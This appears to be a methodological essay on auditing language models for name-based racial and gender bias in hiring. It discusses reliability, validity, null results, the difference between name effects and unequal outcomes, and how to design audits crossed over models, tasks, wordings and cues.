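When the true gap is small, an audit's error can reverse its sign. Suppose a model favours Black-associated names by half a point, and the audit's typical error (its standard error) is also half a point. About 16% of such audits will find a gap in favour of White-associated names, and two such audits will disagree about which group is favoured about 27% of the time.

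This explains some of the disagreement described in the third premise, but not the opposite results on gender for GPT-3.5, which came from very large audits.

Language models aren't always inconsistent. *BiasLab* (2026) measured models' leanings on six workplace topics, including employment gaps and AI-assisted hiring, in 12 languages. The size of the leanings varied by up to 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2, but no language reversed the overall direction on any topic. The study didn't use names, so it can't show that name effects are stable, but it does show that a model's leanings can pass the kind of test the sceptic proposes.

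### Which measurements are equivalent

Vohra and Ravikiran point out that published audits differ in models, materials, cues and measures all at once. If two audits tested different models, their disagreement is no evidence against either model having a stable disposition, because each model may consistently favour a different group.

Disagreement between audits of the same model is harder to explain away, but whether two tasks count as equivalent depends on the claim being tested. Scoring résumés and answering yes or no are both fair tests of the claim that GPT-3.5 favours women, so opposite results count against it. A yes-or-no audit doesn't test the narrower claim that GPT-3.5 gives women higher scores out of 100 on résumés for entry-level jobs.

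Someone who claims that a model has a stable disposition to favour women can answer every contrary result by saying that the task was different, but each such answer narrows the claim. After enough of them, the claim is only that the model favours women in one kind of task. A reversal between tasks refutes the general claim but not this narrower one.

### Three readings of a measured gap

If a gap in a name audit reflects a general preference for a group, the model should favour that group across tasks, wordings and cues, except where the gap is small enough for chance to reverse it. The preference should also appear in unfavourable decisions, so a model that favours women for promotion should select them less often for layoffs.

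Disagreement between audits could reflect a conditional disposition, in which the model favours the same group whenever the task and prompt are the same but may favour another when either changes. Evidence for this would be a gap between groups that persists with new résumés, new names and a second run, but consistently reverses when the auditor switches to another task.

The third possibility is that the gap is an artefact of wording or sampling. It would then vanish or change sign when the auditor rephrases the prompt without changing the task, or corrects a mistake in how the names were matched to applications.

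Vohra and Ravikiran found such a mistake in their own data. When they reworded their instructions for a subset of the hiring applications, the ratings seemed to shift against Black-associated names by 0.32 points. But the Black-associated names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the comparison group. On applications that both groups shared, the effect of the rewording was about 0.01 points.

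This invented example shows why an average can't distinguish these readings. Two models each do two hiring tasks, and each cell gives the gap in percentage points.

| | Yes or no on one candidate | Choice between two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 points for Black names | 2 points for White names |
| Model B | 2 points for White names | 2 points for Black names |

The average of the four cells is zero, as is the average for each model and each task. Suppose the auditor repeats the audit with new résumés and gets exactly the same table. Someone who knows both the model and the task can then predict which group is favoured every time, but someone who knows only one of them can do no better than chance.

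If four teams each audited one cell, two would report a bias in one direction and two in the other, and a review that averaged their results would report no bias. The review would be wrong about all four cells if each kept the same sign on every rerun. But if the signs changed at random, the review would be right and the four papers would have reported noise. The first run looks the same in both cases, so only repeating the audits can distinguish them.

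A model can also react strongly to certain names without consistently leaning for or against them. In Nghiem and colleagues' audit of résumé summaries, Hispanic, Asian and White women's names were often among those that produced the greatest number of unusually large changes in the assessments. The direction of the changes differed between models, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to the names, not as a stable bias that the models share.

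### Whether a result repeats

Test-retest reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 in a statistical model of teaching quality one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely improves that much in a year, so the score was probably measuring something else as well.

The closest study of language models is *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), although it tested agreement with stereotypes and not responses to names. Gan and colleagues asked eight models whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotyped statements, putting the question in five ways that meant the same thing, at temperature zero. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

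That figure exaggerates the effect of wording, because some answers change even when the prompt doesn't. Gan and colleagues therefore compared three wordings with three identical calls on the same 320 combinations. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical ones, so more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording appeared without any rewording. The remaining difference of about 4 percentage points is probably a real effect of wording, though the margin of error runs from about 1 to 7.5 points.

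The overall share of stereotypes that a model endorsed also varied with the wording, by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five questions. The ranking of the models from least to most biased barely changed under four of the wordings and changed somewhat more under the fifth.

Changing the task did more. Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of test modelled on well-known benchmarks, and 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models swapped places at least once. Some of these swaps were between near-ties, but in five pairs the difference was clear in both directions. (A swap changes which of two models looks more biased. It doesn't mean that either model changed the group it favours.)

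Name audits have only partly tested whether their results are repeatable. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt, and Nghiem and colleagues regenerated their summaries with a new random seed. Few auditors report how often the same application under the same name gets a different answer, although this is one of the easiest checks to run.

### Whether different tests agree

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Convergent validity is agreement between different ways of measuring what is meant to be the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach add that there must already be some reason to think the other measures are valid, because two tests with the same flaw will agree.

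Checking one list of names against another doesn't show whether an audit's result is peculiar to names, because any such peculiarity would affect both lists. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found almost perfect correlations between name lists. But the changes that names produced in the models' answers correlated at only about 0.84 with those from explicit labels, and dialect correlated at about 0.49 with the other cues.

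Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether artificial bias tests, which they call "trick tests", agree with more realistic tasks. In one trick test, the model had to work out whether "he" or "she" in a sentence referred to a physician or a secretary. In another, they compared the probabilities of male and female words as continuations of a fragment such as "accountant is". The realistic tasks were writing a bedtime story about a child who takes up an occupation, a profile of a software user, and a short exercise for someone learning English.

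They used the same kinds of measure on both sides. If p is the share of an occupation's texts that are about a man and q the share about a woman, skew is the average of p − q over all occupations, and neutrality is the average of |p − q|. A model that always writes about electricians as men and nurses as women has a skew of 0 on those two occupations, because the differences cancel, but its neutrality score is 1, the worst possible. A third measure was how closely the texts followed occupational stereotypes.

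Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial measures. On three realistic tasks, each scored with three measures, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons. Picking a size at random would identify the least biased one three times on average. The results for four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar.

With only nine overlapping comparisons, a moderately useful test could do this badly by chance. The models are also old, and the study covers only gender and occupation. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who hopes to learn about hiring from a word-association test. The realistic tasks also disagreed with each other, so replacing an artificial test with a single realistic one wouldn't solve the problem.

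Predictive validity is the extent to which a measurement predicts other things that should depend on what it measures. For a name audit, the obvious outcome to predict is what happens to applicants when an employer uses the model. No published name audit seems to have tested this. An auditor would need the employer's own prompt, materials and cut-off, which most research teams can't get. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and the audits provide almost no evidence about this aspect of it.

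### What a null result licenses

A gap can be too small for an audit to detect, and Vohra and Ravikiran went further than most to find out how small.

First, they added artificial gaps to some of the rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller gap included zero. The method therefore works for larger gaps but is unreliable for the small ones that people argue about.

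Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests, in which the auditor decides beforehand how large a gap would matter, then checks whether the margin of error excludes a gap that large. They chose 0.067 ranking positions, the largest ranking disparity in *FairFund-Bench*. After they added more rankings, the hiring audit ruled out any penalty for Black-associated names above 0.052 positions. The lending and medical triage audits ruled out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 positions could still exist in either.

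Some null results contain no information about bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, with ties allowed, the models declared a tie every time. They also tied every time when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties are therefore not evidence of racial fairness, because the models were just responding to identical applications as the instructions permitted. To learn anything about race, Vohra and Ravikiran had to use applications of varying quality and give each racial group every level of quality equally often.

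A good null result supports the claim that the average gap is smaller than some value x for the names and prompt tested. It doesn't rule out gaps in opposite directions that cancel out, as in the table above. It also means little if the model can't tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones, as Webster found with some chatbots.

### Name effects and unequal outcomes

A name effect is the difference a name makes when the rest of the application stays the same. Unequal outcomes are differences between the selection rates of real groups, whose applications differ in many ways. A hiring system can have either without the other.

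*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied outcomes in a system that used neither names nor a language model. The vendor, pymetrics, has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to separate the client's current employees from random players, and the model then either recommends each applicant or doesn't. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

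Overall, the system recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants who reported their race. The adverse impact ratio is therefore 0.90, above the regulators' threshold of 0.8. But Bommasani and colleagues argue that the threshold is meant for individual jobs. When they analysed each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. These positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

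Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, gives an example in which opposite gaps in warehouse and finance jobs cancel out when the jobs are pooled. In the actual data, only 0.5% of positions had an adverse ratio for White applicants, so pooling seems mainly to have made gaps that ran in one direction look smaller.

A name audit of this system would have found no bias, because the models had no names to read. The disparities must have come from how the groups' game results related to the employees each model was trained to resemble. Conversely, a large name effect may not show up in the outcomes. Suppose a language model favours Black-associated names by 2 points, while the rest of the files, with names hidden, produces a 10-point gap in favour of White applicants. If the two effects add up, the employer will correctly see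 an 8-point gap in favour of White applicants, and a name audit will correctly find a 2-point bias in favour of Black applicants.

Name effects and unequal outcomes also raise different legal and moral questions. A name effect is unequal treatment of identical applications. Unequal outcomes may prompt an investigation in the United States, but as Bommasani and colleagues note, they don't by themselves make an employer's conduct illegal. The study had no independent measure of applicant quality and doesn't show what employers did with the recommendations.

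A deployed system that scores consistently is easier to audit, but it can also reject the same person repeatedly. The pymetrics models always give the same score to the same game results, and the vendor reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the field experiment by Kline and colleagues and found about as many blanket rejections as independent employers would produce.

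### A design that could support a general claim

To claim that a model favours a group in general, an auditor has to vary the things that such a claim ignores. The minimum is a crossed design, in which every model does every task under every wording and with every cue. For hiring, that could mean:

- four or more models, from different developers
- four tasks, such as rating, yes-or-no screening, pairwise choice and choosing whom to lay off
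- five wordings of each task, some with an employer's own text
- four cues, such as two separate name lists, an explicit label and membership of a student society

Auditors should use the same applications under every identity and run a sample of prompts several times unchanged to measure the noise. Vohra and Ravikiran also recommend including a planted gap and checking that each group has the same applications in every subset of the data.

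Results vary so much because adding pairs under one prompt can't make up for having only one prompt. If the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of t, an auditor who samples k prompts at random estimates the average gap with a standard error of roughly √(t²/k + s²), where s is the error from the limited number of pairs. If t is 2 points and s is 0.15 points (about what 24,024 pairs gave for GPT-3.5-turbo), the standard error with one prompt is 2.0 points, and quadrupling the number of pairs leaves it at 2.0. Spreading the original pairs over 16 prompts reduces it to about 0.5.

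Gan and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They repeatedly drew 200 responses per model from their full set and compared the resulting bias score with the average over all 360 prompt templates that gave a usable choice. When all 200 responses came from one template, the score was off by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Spreading them over 4, 9 and 18 kinds of prompt cut the error to 6.3, 3.8 and about 1.9 points. Choosing prompts at random from the whole set worked almost as well as carefully balancing them. These errors are measured against the benchmark's own average, which may differ from the average over prompts people use in practice.

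The formula also assumes that the prompts vary independently. Wordings of one task tend to resemble each other, so twenty paraphrases of a rating prompt can't replace additional tasks. Four tasks would still give only a rough idea of how much the gap varies between tasks.

The auditor should report that variation, after subtracting what noise alone would produce, along with the average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the two numbers together show how often the direction would hold:

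| Average gap | Standard deviation between conditions | Conditions favouring the same group as the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 98% |
| 2 points | 2 points | 84% |
| 0.5 points | 2 points | 60% |

The first row would justify saying that the model favours a group, but the last wouldn't, even if the average were highly significant, because the claim would get the direction wrong in two out of five conditions. The auditor should also show the individual cells, since an overall figure of 60% could come from one task that always favours one group and another that usually favours the other.

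The design in the list has 320 cells for four models. If 7% of pairs are discordant, measuring the gap in every cell to within 1 point takes about 2,700 pairs per cell, or 1.7 million prompts in all. Tonneau and colleagues sent more than eight times as many prompts and crossed models, tasks and cues, but they studied advice to users. Vohra and Ravikiran crossed five models with three domains and three forms of question, but they signalled race and gender only through names and varied the wording only for hiring.
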